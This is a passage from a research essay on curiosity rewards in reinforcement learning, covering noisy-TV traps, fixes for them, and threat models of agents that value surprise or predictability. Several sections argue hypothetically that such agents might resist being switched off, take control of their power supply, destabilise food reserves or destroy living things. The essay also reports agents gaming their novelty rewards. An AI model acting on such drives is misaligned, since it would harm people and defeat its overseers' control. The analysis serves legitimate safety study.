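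Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Position*, call an object interesting if the agent can expect more compression progress from putting more effort into it. Earlier formulas measure progress only after the agent has done the work, but the agent has to decide what to study beforehand. This raises the question of whether past progress helps predict future progress.

*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) examines how an agent can predict whether a new object will lead to further compression progress. It joins the agent's compressed history and the object into one string, and tracks how the shortest description of that string shrinks as the allowed effort grows. The chance of another breakthrough depends mostly on the stagnation length, which is how far the search has gone since the last one. Each further step without a breakthrough roughly halves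 that chance, so ten such steps reduce it by a factor of about a thousand. The size and number of earlier breakthroughs have little effect, although many practical methods rely on size.

How much further progress the agent should expect also depends on what it assumes about its world. It might assume that short strings are likely, or that strings with short programs are likely. With 20 bits of the description still open to improvement, the second assumption makes a further breakthrough about 19 times as probable as the first does, and the expected saving about 95 times as large. If the agent also assumes that slow programs are unlikely, it should expect almost no further progress.

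The proofs measure effort on a scale that no real computer could reach, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber also ran experiments. They ran every program up to a certain length in three simple systems, for up to 100,000 steps each. These included 34 million starting rows of Rule 110 and 2.3 billion programs in a minimal language called Brainfuck. In all three systems, the longer it had been since the last improvement, the less progress remained. The programs were tiny, and the rule may not hold everywhere. Herrmann and Schmidhuber expect that for things like weather and living organisms, which have new regularities at every scale, a long record of progress will predict further progress, as will recent progress. In their position paper, they warn that AI-generated data may lack this depth and allow some progress at first and then no more.

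The new definition doesn't rule out the encryption machine. Herrmann and Schmidhuber allow an agent to use what it knows about an object's content, so an agent that knows a key is coming can expect a billion bits of progress. If it judged only by its lack of progress, it would give up on the encrypted stream long before the billionth bit. They also say the most interesting case is an object that makes possible shorter descriptions of what the agent already has, as a key does.

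An agent that came to value interestingness in this sense might collect puzzles that it could solve and leave them unsolved, because once a puzzle is solved, there is no more progress to make on it.

### Would a trained agent want the machine?

Yudkowsky's objection is about what maximises the formula. It seems correct for an AI whose goal is the gain in compression, which is the case Arbital describes. But an agent that learned its values from reward may never have come to want compression.

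The agent in the building would have formed its concept of discovery from doors and lifts. After each one, it could predict something it couldn't before. What it learned was also useful for new cases, and it had not arranged the answer in advance. The agent can learn little from the encryption machine that it can reuse, because a key explains one old stream and doesn't help with the next. If its concept of discovery requires lessons that carry over, it will walk past the machine. If the concept is closer to making sense of what looked random, it may never leave. Its training record can't show which concept it formed, because doors and lifts fit both.

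People pay for escape rooms and set each other riddles, so their idea of discovery includes finding some things that were hidden on purpose, but they don't seek out encrypted zeros to watch. This is mild evidence that a learner's idea of discovery can stop well short of the formula's maximum. It may also just mean that the brain's reward for curiosity isn't measured in bits.

An agent that is still learning from the formula may need to meet the machine only once. With α at 0.1, a single round would add 100 million to the value of whatever concept got the credit. By comparison, the agent had earned 80 for the AAAB rule. The designer could cap the reward at each step, but the machine could then send shorter messages and deliver the maximum every time.

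How much harm such an agent would do depends on how it counts discoveries. If it counts the days on which it discovers something, one machine is enough, though it would want to keep that machine running for as long as possible. If it adds up the bits, it would want more machines, and more memory to take in what they produce. The agent that gained ln n units of understanding from n computers stopped at 1/c, because each new computer brought less than the last. Here the hundredth machine brings as many bits as the first. With b as the value of one machine's output and c as the cost to whatever else the agent cares about,

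value = bn − cn

If b is larger than c, the agent builds as many machines as it can. Concern for people would restrain it only if that concern outweighed the value of a whole machine's output. The agent would also have little reason to keep people around out of curiosity, since even the most inventive civilisation would produce discoveries far more slowly than a machine that encrypts zeros.

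## An agent that values unpredictability

An agent that values discovery keeps watching the machine that encrypts zeros only because the machine later reveals the key. An agent that values unpredictability would watch even if the key were never revealed. In the second building, it would go down to the lobby and watch the static, even though it would learn nothing from it.

"Unpredictability" can mean at least three things. The agent might value its own surprise, measured by how far an event departs from its prediction. It might value observations that look random, even when it knows what is coming. Or it might value events that nobody could predict even with full knowledge of how they come about, whether or not it observes them.

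Live static looks random, surprises the agent and is unpredictable, so it can't be used to distinguish agents that value different ones of these properties. If somebody loops a ten-second recording of static until the agent has memorized every frame, the frames still look random, but they no longer surprise the agent, and nothing unpredictable is happening. If a sealed box tosses a coin every second and never shows the result, unpredictable events are happening, and the agent may know this, but it sees none of them. A lift can provide only surprise. If an engineer reprograms it overnight so that the button for the third floor leads to the fifth, the trip surprises the agent, but the fifth floor still looks orderly and the engineer could have predicted the trip.

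| Situation | Surprises the agent | Looks random | Nobody could predict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live static | yes | yes | yes |
| Recording the agent knows by heart | no | yes | no |
| Coin in a sealed box | no | no | yes |
| Reprogrammed lift | yes | no | no |

An agent that values its own surprise gets less of it as it learns, because better predictions make later events less surprising. It would have a reason to forget a recording it had watched and watch it again, whereas an agent that values understanding or discovery would gain nothing by forgetting.

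The doors in the training building were more like the lift than like static. A kitchen behind a door surprised the agent, but it didn't look random, and the architect knew it was there. So if the agent had all three concepts from the start, its rewards would favour valuing its own surprise over the other two. Training around televisions or dice wouldn't favour any one of the three, because there they occur together.

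### A television in a maze

Most of the evidence about agents and randomness comes from experiments with simulated televisions. For *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) built a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forwards, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It got one point for reaching the goal. Agents given only this point never found the goal. Agents also rewarded for prediction error usually ended up reaching it every time.

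Burda and colleagues then added a television and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. They report that the television "drastically slows down learning", and show the effect in learning curves but give no number for the slowdown. With long enough training, some agents still eventually reached the goal consistently.

The remote control matters because it defeats a filter that one version of the agent used. This version measured prediction error only on features of the picture that helped a network work out which action the agent had just taken. Such features tend to leave out things the agent can't affect, so they might filter out a television that changes by itself. They don't filter out the random channel when the agent switches the television, because the agent is then affecting the picture.

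Burda and colleagues point out that an agent can fall into the same trap without true randomness if its learning algorithm is poor, its model is too simple or it sees only part of the world. A pack of cards in a fixed order would trap an agent that couldn't remember the order.

They built the maze because they had not noticed the trap in any of the video games they tried. *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2022) describes one in the game Bank Heist, where the player drives around mazes robbing banks. The banks move to random places whenever the car enters or leaves a maze, and the agent can't predict when its dynamite will go off. An agent rewarded for prediction error repeatedly drove in and out of the mazes, dropping dynamite as it went.

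### Subtracting the expected noise

A designer who wants to keep rewarding prediction error has to exclude the part of it that learning can't reduce. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same work, divides the expected squared error into three parts. The first is noise in the world. The second comes from using the wrong kind of model, and would remain on average whatever the agent had experienced. The third comes from having seen too little data, and shrinks as the agent sees more. An exploring agent should look for the third part, but it observes only the total error.

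Their remedy is to have the agent predict how wrong it will be:

reward = (x − p)² − ηv

As before, x is what the agent observes and p is what it predicted. The spread the agent expects around its prediction because of noise is v, and η is a weight the designer picks. On the coin screen, p is 0.5 and the squared error is always 0.25. An agent that has learned this sets v to 0.25, so each flip earns no reward when η is 1.

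Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested the remedy in a grid of four or six rooms, where a useless action filled about half of the next observation with random numbers. With this noise available, an agent rewarded for plain prediction error visited far fewer places, while an agent with the corrected reward was almost unaffected. In Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, the useless action replaced the next frame with random photographs. The corrected reward again did best when the noise was available.

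Two other methods, which researchers had believed resistant to noise, failed in the video games. Random network distillation has the agent predict what a fixed, randomly built network will output for the current picture. The agent can in principle learn the output for any picture, but if every picture is new, there is always another output to learn. The other method, which had coped with the noise in the grid, trains several models and rewards the agent where their predictions differ. Those predictions should eventually converge even when the next picture is unpredictable, but an endless supply of new pictures can keep them different for a long time.

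One weakness of the correction is that it depends on the settings. With the setting the researchers chose for the grid, the agent found 100 new places without noise and 92 with it. When they made the training penalty for expecting a large spread ten times stronger, it found 85 without noise and only 5 with it.

The agent can also mistake a pattern for noise if it hasn't noticed the pattern. Suppose it watches the AAAB screen without noticing the order. It expects A three times in four, which gives an average squared error of 0.1875. A coin with the same bias would give the same error. If the agent sets v accordingly, it earns nothing on average and has no incentive to look for the pattern.

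The correction can also be too strong. In the two video games, the researchers set η at 2. At that weight, the agent would earn −0.25 for each coin flip, so it would learn to avoid randomness instead of ignoring it. They also warn that the estimate of noise may be unreliable in unfamiliar situations, where an exploring agent spends much of its time.

### Making sense of an outcome afterwards

Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022), in *Curiosity in Hindsight*, avoid estimating the noise. They imagine someone who bets that a hidden die will show a six, and loses. Nobody could have predicted the loss, but afterwards the player can infer that the die showed something from one to five, which made the loss inevitable. A player who can explain every result in this way understands the game and has nothing to learn from further bets.

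Their agent therefore looks back at each outcome and summarizes the chance events behind it. It then tries to reconstruct the outcome from the earlier situation, its own action and this summary, and earns reward when the reconstruction is poor. On the coin screen, "the coin came up B" is enough to reconstruct the picture, so the reward disappears.

The agent could cheat by copying every outcome into its summary, which would also remove the reward for things it could learn. To prevent this, the formula adds reward whenever the summary contains something that the situation and action already determined. On the pattern screen, the three previous pictures determine when B will come, so a "B" in the summary wouldn't count as pure chance.

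Jarrett and colleagues tried this in a small maze with moving blocks. Without noise, BYOL-Explore, a leading method based on prediction error, reached every part of the maze. When the blocks moved at random, it rarely got beyond the first two parts. When doing nothing produced a screen of random pixels, it kept doing nothing. With hindsight added, the same method explored the whole maze in all these conditions. It also explored most of the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge when the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of carrying out its new one. Under the same conditions, and with no reward from the game, the original method made almost no progress.

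The proof that the reward eventually vanishes assumes that the agent's networks can represent how the world works. If a network is too small, the agent could keep earning reward from its own limitations. The check on cheating also relies on a trained network, which can detect only the regularities it has learned, so it might still treat an unnoticed pattern as random. No remedy can remove this difficulty entirely, because a good encryption of a billion zeros looks just like noise to an agent without the key.

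### Work from 2025 and 2026

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* describes the problem as still open. Its method rewards learning progress, using a second network to estimate how wrong the previous version of the model would have been on average. In one test, a handwritten 0 was always followed by the same 0, while a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. With this method, the rewards for both fell to zero after about 150 steps. With the correction that subtracts expected noise, they took about 400 steps to reach zero, and the random digits temporarily produced higher rewards than the predictable ones.

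Another test used a simulated car in a valley, with an extra action that replaced the car's true position and speed with random numbers. The researchers measured how much of the range of positions and speeds each agent covered:

| Reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement between models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Prediction error minus expected noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
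| Prediction error on features the agent affects | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Learning progress lost the least, but two of the other methods covered more than it did when there was no noise. Its lead with noise is also uncertain, because there were only five runs and its results varied by almost 15 percentage points. The expected-noise correction did poorly here but succeeded in Mavor-Parker's experiments, and each of these methods has looked best in tests that its own inventors designed.

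Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove how surprise divides up for an ideal predictor:

expected surprise = expected information gain + irreducible randomness

After a hundred flips of the coin, with heads and tails about equal, the next flip has an expected surprise of 1 bit. About 0.007 bits of this is information about the coin's bias, and the other 0.993 is randomness.

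In one experiment, agents learned to play Mastermind, a game in which a player guesses a hidden row of colours and gets feedback on each guess. Agents rewarded for surprise did nearly as well as possible in the ordinary game. In a noisy version, whenever a guess included one particular colour, the game replaced that colour with a random one before giving feedback. In this version, the agents rewarded for surprise did worse than agents that guessed at random.

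An alternative reward solved this problem by measuring how much worse later predictions become when one observation is blanked out of the record. Static earns nothing, because losing one frame doesn't make the next any harder to predict. But Elmoznino and colleagues prove that the measure is biased in worlds where one state leads to the next. Suppose a screen shows a random picture and changes it every ten seconds or so. Each picture helps to predict the next second, so it earns reward, although it teaches the agent nothing about how the screen works. They also prove that no reward based on a finite number of such predictions equals information gain in every world.

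Some remedies go further and penalise randomness. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) proposes a reward for reducible uncertainty together with a penalty for random outcomes. Once the agent has learned how part of its world works, the reward fades but the penalty remains, so it favours the more predictable options. That may be useful in a robot, but it might also teach an agent to value predictability, which would give it a reason to jam the lifts so that their movements were easier to predict.

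### What staying at the television shows

An agent earns reward for staying at the television. Its behaviour shows that the formula rewards randomness and that the agent has learned to collect the reward, but not that the agent has a concept of unpredictability or would seek out randomness without the reward.

There are simpler explanations. Burda's maze had one television and one action that changed the channel, so the agent may have learned to value only that action. It may value new pictures, whether or not it can predict them. Or it may value having an effect on things. Viteri and colleagues considered a reward for the agent's influence over a future observation, and applied it to their machine with an alarm and a display. Every policy that maximises this reward keeps the display on, because pressing the buttons changes the digits. An agent could stay at a television with a remote control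 for the same reason.

The agent may not even represent its own surprise. In Jarrett's experiments, the predictive model is used only to calculate the reward. A separate process trains the agent to choose actions that lead to reward, and this process doesn't need access to the model's predictions. The agent might have learned on its own which situations are unpredictable, but the experiments don't establish that it did.

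The Mastermind results are somewhat better evidence. The unreliable colour changed from game to game and nobody told the agents which one it was, so they couldn't simply have learned to favour a particular colour. Their poor scores suggest that they learned to find noise, or at least to guess in a way that produces it. However, the agents only encountered one kind of noise in one kind of game.

A more telling test would be to stop the training, switch off the reward and give the agent an unfamiliar source of randomness, such as a machine that rolls dice. The old television would stay, but stuck on one channel. If the agent went to the dice, it would have learned something more general than a liking for televisions. The researchers would also need a second machine that gave the agent just as much control and showed equally new sights, but in an order the agent already knew. If the agent still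 preferred the dice, newness and control couldn't explain the preference.

The looped recording, the reprogrammed lift and the sealed box could then show which kind of unpredictability the agent valued. The box is the hardest to use, because the agent has to know about coin tosses that it will never see. The agents in the television experiments had no evident way to represent tosses they couldn't see.

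### People in a random part of the world

In a 2025 study, *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues tested whether people are susceptible to noisy televisions. Most people find static boring, but the task was more like changing channels. Participants saw one picture at a time and clicked one of three disks to move to another. Three of the 61 pictures were goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. Participants knew about the goals and their values, but not how many pictures there were, and they had to find a goal five times.

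A click at one point on the route led to a set of 50 other pictures. At each of these, one disk led back to the route and the other two led at random to another of the 50. This part contained no money. The researchers arranged the routes so that everybody would almost certainly find the same goal every time. That goal was worth 2 francs to some participants, 3 to others and 4 to the rest.

The researchers analysed data from 57 of the 63 participants. Those who had found the 2-franc goal kept going back to the random part, and their searches got no shorter from the second round to the fifth. They had a reason to search, because they knew better goals existed. But some of those who had found the 4-franc goal also spent time in the random part, although there was nothing better to find.

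Afterwards, the researchers asked everyone to draw how the pictures were connected, and 30 of the 57 drew the entire path from the dead ends to the last picture before the goal, so they weren't simply lost.

The researchers then compared models of what people were seeking. The best model assumed that people sought novelty, calculated from how rarely a picture had appeared so far. The information gain model came second, ahead of the surprise model. The novelty model correctly predicted over 40 per cent of clicks in the first round and over 60 per cent in the fifth, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

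The participants seem to have been drawn to a random part of their world, but probably not because it was random. The 50 pictures appeared in no particular order, so each one stayed rare, and that rarity may have attracted the participants. This could also explain why people can get bored with static and still scroll through videos for hours, a comparison the researchers also make. To a person, one frame of static looks much like another, whereas each video is visibly different.

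The model has 27 adjustable parameters, and Modirshanechi and colleagues regard it as a summary of people's clicks, not as proof of what they were thinking. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* notes that people sometimes explore by avoiding what they are unsure of instead of seeking it out.

A random part with only two pictures would help separate the desire for rarity from the desire for surprise. Both pictures would soon be familiar, so people who wanted rare pictures would lose interest, while people who wanted surprises would keep clicking.

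## From watching randomness to making the world chaotic

People in that experiment could only click through random pictures that the researchers had provided. A capable agent that valued unpredictability could make its own, perhaps at other people's expense. The argument that it would do so has five premises:

1. The agent values unpredictability for its own sake.
2. It can make more unpredictability than it would find by looking.
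3. It always prefers more unpredictability to less.
4. A small source of randomness, such as a screen of static, would not satisfy it.
5. Nothing else it values outweighs the gain.

If all five are true, the agent has a reason to spread disorder as widely as it can. Most of the dispute is about whether a small source of randomness would satisfy the agent, because an agent that gets everything it wants from a screen has no reason to disrupt anything else.

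### Making unpredictability instead of finding it

The television experiments don't show that any trained agent values unpredictability for its own sake, so that remains an assumption. There is better evidence that an agent can create more unpredictability than it finds. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) used a version of Montezuma's Revenge that sometimes repeated the agent's previous action. An agent rewarded for prediction error ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, where a small random event made a large difference. A repeated step hardly changes the picture in the middle of a room, but at the edge it determines which room the agent sees next.

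A more capable agent could do something similar with an investment fund, by tossing a coin to decide whether to buy or sell. It would need the coin because it isn't surprised by results it foresees. Suppose it plans to crash the stock market and is 99.9 per cent sure of success. Finding out whether the plan worked gives an expected surprise of about 0.011 bits, while a fair coin toss gives 1 bit, nearly 90 times as much. The aftermath would be harder to predict than the crash itself, so some catastrophes might still appeal to the agent, though for their uncertain results rather than their size.

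### Wanting more, and wanting other things

Whether the agent always prefers more unpredictability depends on its training. In the training building, every new room earned one point, however surprising it was, so the agent might only want each day to include something it didn't expect. A reward for prediction error would give more points for larger surprises. But the agent would have learned this only for surprises of the sizes it met in training, and for larger ones its value function might keep rising or level off.

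The agent will probably value other things too, since designers usually add a novelty reward to a reward for some task. Burda and colleagues gave their main agent the game score as well as a novelty reward based on random network distillation. Their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms in the first level. Once an agent had collected all the points it knew how to get reliably, it often started playing with dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a moving skull, moving in between laser gates, and getting on and off disappearing bridges.

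In this case the agent collected its points before taking risks, which is mildly reassuring. The agent that went back and forth between two rooms is less reassuring, because it could also earn points but its final average score was 400, compared with 2,497 for an agent trained without any novelty reward. Randomness may have drawn it away from the points, or it may never have learned how to get more of them.

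The skull-jumping is also weak evidence that the agent prefers unpredictability, because an agent that wanted only rare sights would behave the same way. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous situations are hard to reach, so the agent has seen few of them, and its reward is higher for unfamiliar pictures.

An agent that valued only unpredictability would still have a reason to preserve some order, because it needs electricity and working computers, and general chaos would threaten both.

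### One camera and one screen

Suppose the agent wants its own sensory surprise, and its only sense is a camera with a million pixels. The camera records each pixel as one of 256 levels of brightness, which takes 8 bits, and takes 30 pictures a second:

1,000,000 × 8 × 30 = 240,000,000 bits per second

An agent that predicts as well as possible can average at most eight bits of surprise per pixel, whatever the camera sees. A screen of static reaches this limit if each pixel takes any of the 256 levels with equal probability, independently of the others. Static in pure black and white would produce only an eighth as much surprise. A laptop can generate the 256-level kind by encrypting a file.

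Footage of a riot, a hurricane or a city the agent had set on fire would give it much less surprise than the screen at home could, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness and each picture looks much like the last. Video services can send pictures of about this size in a few million bits a second, partly by discarding detail.

Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, derived how an agent would divide its time if it wanted its observations to be as varied as possible. They assumed that it could divide its time freely and could always tell which place it was in. If h is the number of bits of randomness in each picture at a place, then

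share of time at a place ∝ 2^h

A room with one lamp that shows one of two colours at random has h = 1, so the agent spends twice as long there as in a room where nothing changes. With ten such lamps, it spends 1,024 times as long. The screen of static has h = 8 million, so in practice the agent never leaves.

This conclusion might not hold if the agent can get more cameras. If it wants as many surprising bits as possible in total, a thousand cameras facing a thousand screens are a thousand times better than one. Such an agent could be dangerous in the same way as the one that covers the Earth with computers to calculate π. But a world full of screens and cameras would not be chaotic. The agent would take people's land and electricity, and it would have no reason to start a war among them except to get those resources.

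### What it would take to keep the screen

An agent whose camera is already full, and which doesn't want another, can still make the supply last longer. Let S be the surprise it gets in a year, p the yearly risk that somebody removes the screen, and d the yearly rate at which it discounts the future. Then

expected total = S / (p + d)

If the agent doesn't discount the future, cutting the risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent a year multiplies the total by ten. If d is 1, so that surprise a year from now counts for about a third as much as surprise today, the same cut adds less than 1 per cent. An agent that cares about the distant future would therefore put almost all its effort into protecting the screen.

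An agent that wanted only static might, like one that wants only reward, try to control its power supply and stop people from switching it off. Wars and power cuts would also be threats, so it might try to make the rest of the world more orderly, with itself in control.

*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, healthy, free people are not an efficient means of producing truths. They aren't an efficient means of producing static either, but the agent with one camera needs so few resources that it hardly has to compete with people for them. People matter to it mainly because they might interfere.

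So people could bargain with the agent by letting it keep the screen, which uses well under a dollar's worth of electricity a day, in return for useful work. But their promise would only reduce the risk of losing the screen, so an agent able to take control might not settle for it. Trying to take control is also risky, though, and a weak agent would probably do better to accept the bargain.

### Agents that a screen would not satisfy

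The camera sets a limit only for an agent that cares about what it observes. If the agent values unpredictable events in the world, the coin in a sealed box counts, and there is no obvious limit to how many such events it could want. It still has no reason to disturb a market, because electronic coin-tossers are cheap and a warehouse full of them would produce more random events than any stock exchange. To prefer the stock exchange, the agent would need a concept of unpredictability that excludes coin-tossers, perhaps because the unpredictable events in its training were things that people did.

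The agent might also lose interest in one kind of noise, since a pseudo-count bonus for static can eventually fade. An agent that came to value variety under such a reward would move on from static to dice, then to something else. Markets, weather and societies would attract it because they produce many kinds of surprise.

The agent could change what happens in a chaotic system, such as the weather, with little effort. If small differences in the weather doubled every day, a disturbance one millionth the size of a storm would grow to the size of a storm in about 20 days. But this sensitivity already makes the weather unpredictable three weeks ahead, so a small push would only replace one unpredictable future with another.

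To add unpredictability, the agent would have to weaken whatever keeps a system steady. Grain reserves steady the price of bread, dams even out the flow of rivers, and courts make it easier to predict whether people will keep their contracts. If bread could have two equally likely prices next month with reserves and a hundred equally likely prices without them, removing the reserves would raise the expected surprise from 1 bit to 6.6 bits. The case for deliberate chaos is most plausible here, because the agent would earn more reward by emptying the granaries than by watching the market, and people would go hungry.

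### Disordered molecules and dull events

How destructive this agent would be depends on the level at which it looks for unpredictability. If it burned everything on a planet, the molecules would end up more disordered, and listing the position and speed of each would take more bits. But events on the planet would be easy to predict, because there would be nothing but ash from one day to the next.

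Large numbers of independent random events tend to average out. In 100 coin tosses, the share of heads typically differs from half by about 5 percentage points, and in a trillion tosses by about 0.00005 percentage points. A handful of ash contains far more than a trillion molecules, so its temperature and weight stay almost perfectly steady even though the molecules move randomly. Events in a society don't average out so reliably, because one invention or one assassination can change what millions of people do next.

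An agent that valued disorder among molecules might therefore burn the planet, or watch the Sun instead, which has vastly more particles in random motion. An agent that valued surprising events would lose most of what it wanted if the planet burned, so it would have a reason to keep people around. This fits Musk's view, reported by Fortune (2023), that humanity is more interesting than the other planets and moons combined.

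A reward for novelty isn't in itself a reason to keep people comfortable. The agent might prefer a country whose government falls every week to one with fixed election dates. But a starving population spends its time looking for food, which is easy to predict, while people who can rely on their harvests and contracts have time to invent things, so the most surprising society might be a fairly stable one. Nobody knows which conditions would produce the most surprise, and an agent that got better at predicting people would have to keep changing those conditions to go on being surprised.

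Training helps determine the level of abstraction at which an agent values novelty. An agent that earned its rewards from raw pictures might care about unpredictable pixels, so a screen of static would satisfy it. One that earned them in a building full of people might care about something closer to events it didn't expect.

### Keeping the game going

Experiments give some idea of whether agents rewarded for novelty or surprise preserve their surroundings or wreck them. In the two-player version of Pong, Burda and colleagues had a single network control both paddles and rewarded it only for prediction error. The rallies got longer and longer, whereas a player who wanted to win would have tried to make the other side miss. Eventually the rallies became too long for the emulator (the program that imitates the old game console) to handle, and the background began changing colour at random and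 the paddles stopped responding.

Nothing suggests that the agent was trying to break its world to get random colours, though it might look that way. It couldn't have known about the colours before the first breakdown, and once they appeared, its policy failed. It had learned to keep the ball in play, which takes skill and preserves the game.

In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the same kind of agent tried to stay alive. According to Burda and colleagues, it did so because the pattern of remaining bricks gets more complicated as the game goes on, whereas losing all its lives brings back the complete wall, which it has seen many times. They had removed the signal that marks the end of a game, so death was an event like any other, and the agent avoided it because it led back to a familiar screen. The long rallies in Pong may have a similar explanation, since a new serve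 is also familiar.

In other games, rewarding novelty led to reckless behaviour. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) placed a simulated human figure at the edge of a cliff, already moving forwards. Agents rewarded for novelty or surprise learned to jump off, because there are many ways to fall. On a treadmill, they rolled around. In Tetris, they built increasingly varied heaps of blocks instead of clearing rows, and their scores got worse. These heaps are the closest the experiments came to deliberate disorder. But Tetris restarts when a game goes badly, so the agent could make a mess and still get more blocks, whereas an agent that wrecked a real economy might not get a new one.

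An agent can also protect an unpredictable thing to keep watching it. In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) put an agent in the middle of an arena in the game Doom, where it could turn and shoot at approaching monsters. They rewarded it for observations that changed its beliefs about the current state of its surroundings. They had warned that an agent with this reward might cause chaotic events that it only partly understood. In the arena, the agent turned until a monster was close, then swung its view back and forth around the monster. It killed an average of 0.2 monsters per game, compared with 14.2 for an agent acting at random. Killing a monster would have removed a source of unexpected observations. This is some evidence against the idea that an agent that values surprise will come to value destruction, though this agent had few ways to create disorder.

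### Two policies in one body

Fickinger and colleagues came closer to testing what happens when somebody tries to restore order. They trained two policies that took turns controlling one agent. The Control policy earned reward when the agent's observations were predictable. The Explore policy earned reward when the observations during Control's turn were surprising. Explore therefore had to leave the agent in a situation that Control couldn't quickly make predictable.

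One test had a quiet room and a room of randomly changing colours, with a door between them. Control first learned to go to the quiet room. Explore then learned to return to the noisy room and move as far from the door as it could, so that Control would run out of time on the way back. Control responded by going into the quiet room and shutting the door, which made it harder for Explore to get out.

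The contest shows how rewarding surprise that persists despite someone's efforts to remove it can favour situations that are hard to undo. A capable agent with a similar aim might sabotage repairs as well as cause damage. Explore, however, only took the agent to existing noise and never created any.

Fickinger and colleagues also proved that under certain conditions this contest makes the agent explore widely instead of staying with the noise. The proof assumes that Control can always reach a quiet place by the end of its turn. Explore then gets no reward from noise and does best by varying which quiet place Control ends up in. The proof would not apply if Explore could make disorder that Control couldn't escape. In an experiment with four rooms, the combined agent visited all of them during training.

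In another test, an agent rewarded by random network distillation never learned to press a switch that stopped the random colours. This would be expected if the agent valued the colours, but also if it had no interest in the switch. A better test of whether such an agent would deliberately create chaos would start with the colours off and measure how often the agent turned them on.

### Agents rewarded for less surprise

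Berseth and colleagues reversed the usual reward. SMiRL, their method, keeps a running estimate p of how likely each situation is, based on what the agent has met so far in the current game, and pays

reward = log p(s)

for arriving in situation s. This is the surprise formula without its minus sign, so familiar situations earn more. With no reward for playing well, the agent learned to clear rows in Tetris without losing, because a nearly empty board is more predictable than a heap. At the edge of the cliff it braced itself against the ground. It would also put up with some surprise early on to avoid more later. In a haunted house where the doors moved between games, it searched for the way to a room that its pursuers couldn't enter, though it first needed an added reward for exploring to discover that room.

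Berseth and colleagues then compared how unpredictable the agent's situation was when it sought novelty, acted at random or reduced surprise. The table gives estimates of the average surprise in five games. The numbers can be compared only within a row, and they can be negative because the method uses probability densities.

| Game | Seeking novelty | Acting at random | Reducing surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
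| Tetris | 18.6 | 17.1 | 5.2 |
| Doom, dodging fireballs | −4.7 | −5.9 | −13.2 |
| Doom, holding a line | 19.6 | 19.9 | −23.4 |
| Carnival | 151.2 | 130.8 | 107.7 |
| Gravitar | 198.6 | 167.8 | 141.3 |

In Tetris and Doom, seeking novelty produced about as much disorder as acting at random. Things go wrong in these games without any help, so the agent could find novelty by letting the game run. In Carnival and Gravitar, seeking novelty produced clearly more disorder than acting at random. Berseth (2020), in *Emergent behavior by minimizing chaos*, argues that the real world is more like Tetris and Doom, since weather and other creatures supply plenty of novelty. If so, an agent that sought novelty would often have little reason to add disorder. This applies less to an agent that always wants more novelty. Also, the agents in these games were seeking unfamiliar pictures, which are not always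 the most unpredictable ones.

Rewarding an agent for less surprise also causes problems. In Doom, the SMiRL agent tried to die as quickly as possible because each death returned it to a familiar starting point, so Berseth and colleagues had to make it invulnerable during training. In Tetris, they had to let play continue after a loss because the agent would otherwise stack its blocks in a single tower to end the game early. The method can still be useful in a narrower setting. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) describes a simulation in which adding a small SMiRL reward to the main one made energy use steadier.

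Such an agent affects its surroundings differently depending on whether it is rewarded for predictable observations or a predictable world. Rhinehart and colleagues compared the two in a pair of rooms, one empty and one with moving dots that the agent could stop by tagging. An agent rewarded for predictable observations often stayed in the empty room and stopped only 25 per cent of the dots, fewer than an agent acting at random. An agent rewarded for making its beliefs about the rooms certain and unchanging searched for the dots and stopped 95 per cent. In the Doom arena, the second kind of agent killed an average of 28.2 monsters.

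Rhinehart and colleagues warn that if an agent like this were released among living things without safeguards, it might learn to trap or destroy them, unless it expected cooperating with them to leave it less uncertain. These experiments are therefore more direct evidence that an agent might destroy living things to make the world predictable than to make it chaotic.

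## Finding out which concept an agent values, and whether training can still change it

Most of those researchers observed their agents in the environments where they had trained them, where agents with different values can act alike. To find out which concept an agent values, researchers would have to train it where understanding, discovery and unpredictability occur together, then make it choose among them.

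### A test with four choices

Experimenters could train the agent in the building of closed doors. They would then switch off the novelty reward, so that the agent couldn't learn which options earn reward and choose those. They would also freeze its value function, because otherwise its first look at an option could change the values they were trying to measure.

The world-model has to keep learning, since an agent that can't learn can't come to understand anything. Byrnes would likewise consider pausing updates to an AGI's desires but not to its knowledge of the world, as *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* explains. (In many current agents, one network does both jobs, so freezing it stops both. Such an agent can still learn during the test if it has a memory of recent events.)

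The agent then gets four options:

- **Static.** A screen shows live random noise.
- **A solved textbook.** The agent has already worked through the book, which is no use for anything else. It can spend some battery charge to keep its memory of the contents, or let the experimenters erase it.
- **An unsolved puzzle.** The agent has never seen it, but could learn the rule behind it.
- **A forgotten puzzle.** The agent once solved it, and the experimenters have erased the solution from its memory. They tell the agent this and offer it a saved copy.

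| What the agent values | Static | Solved textbook | Unsolved puzzle | Forgotten puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | ignores it | pays to keep its memory | works on it | takes the saved copy |
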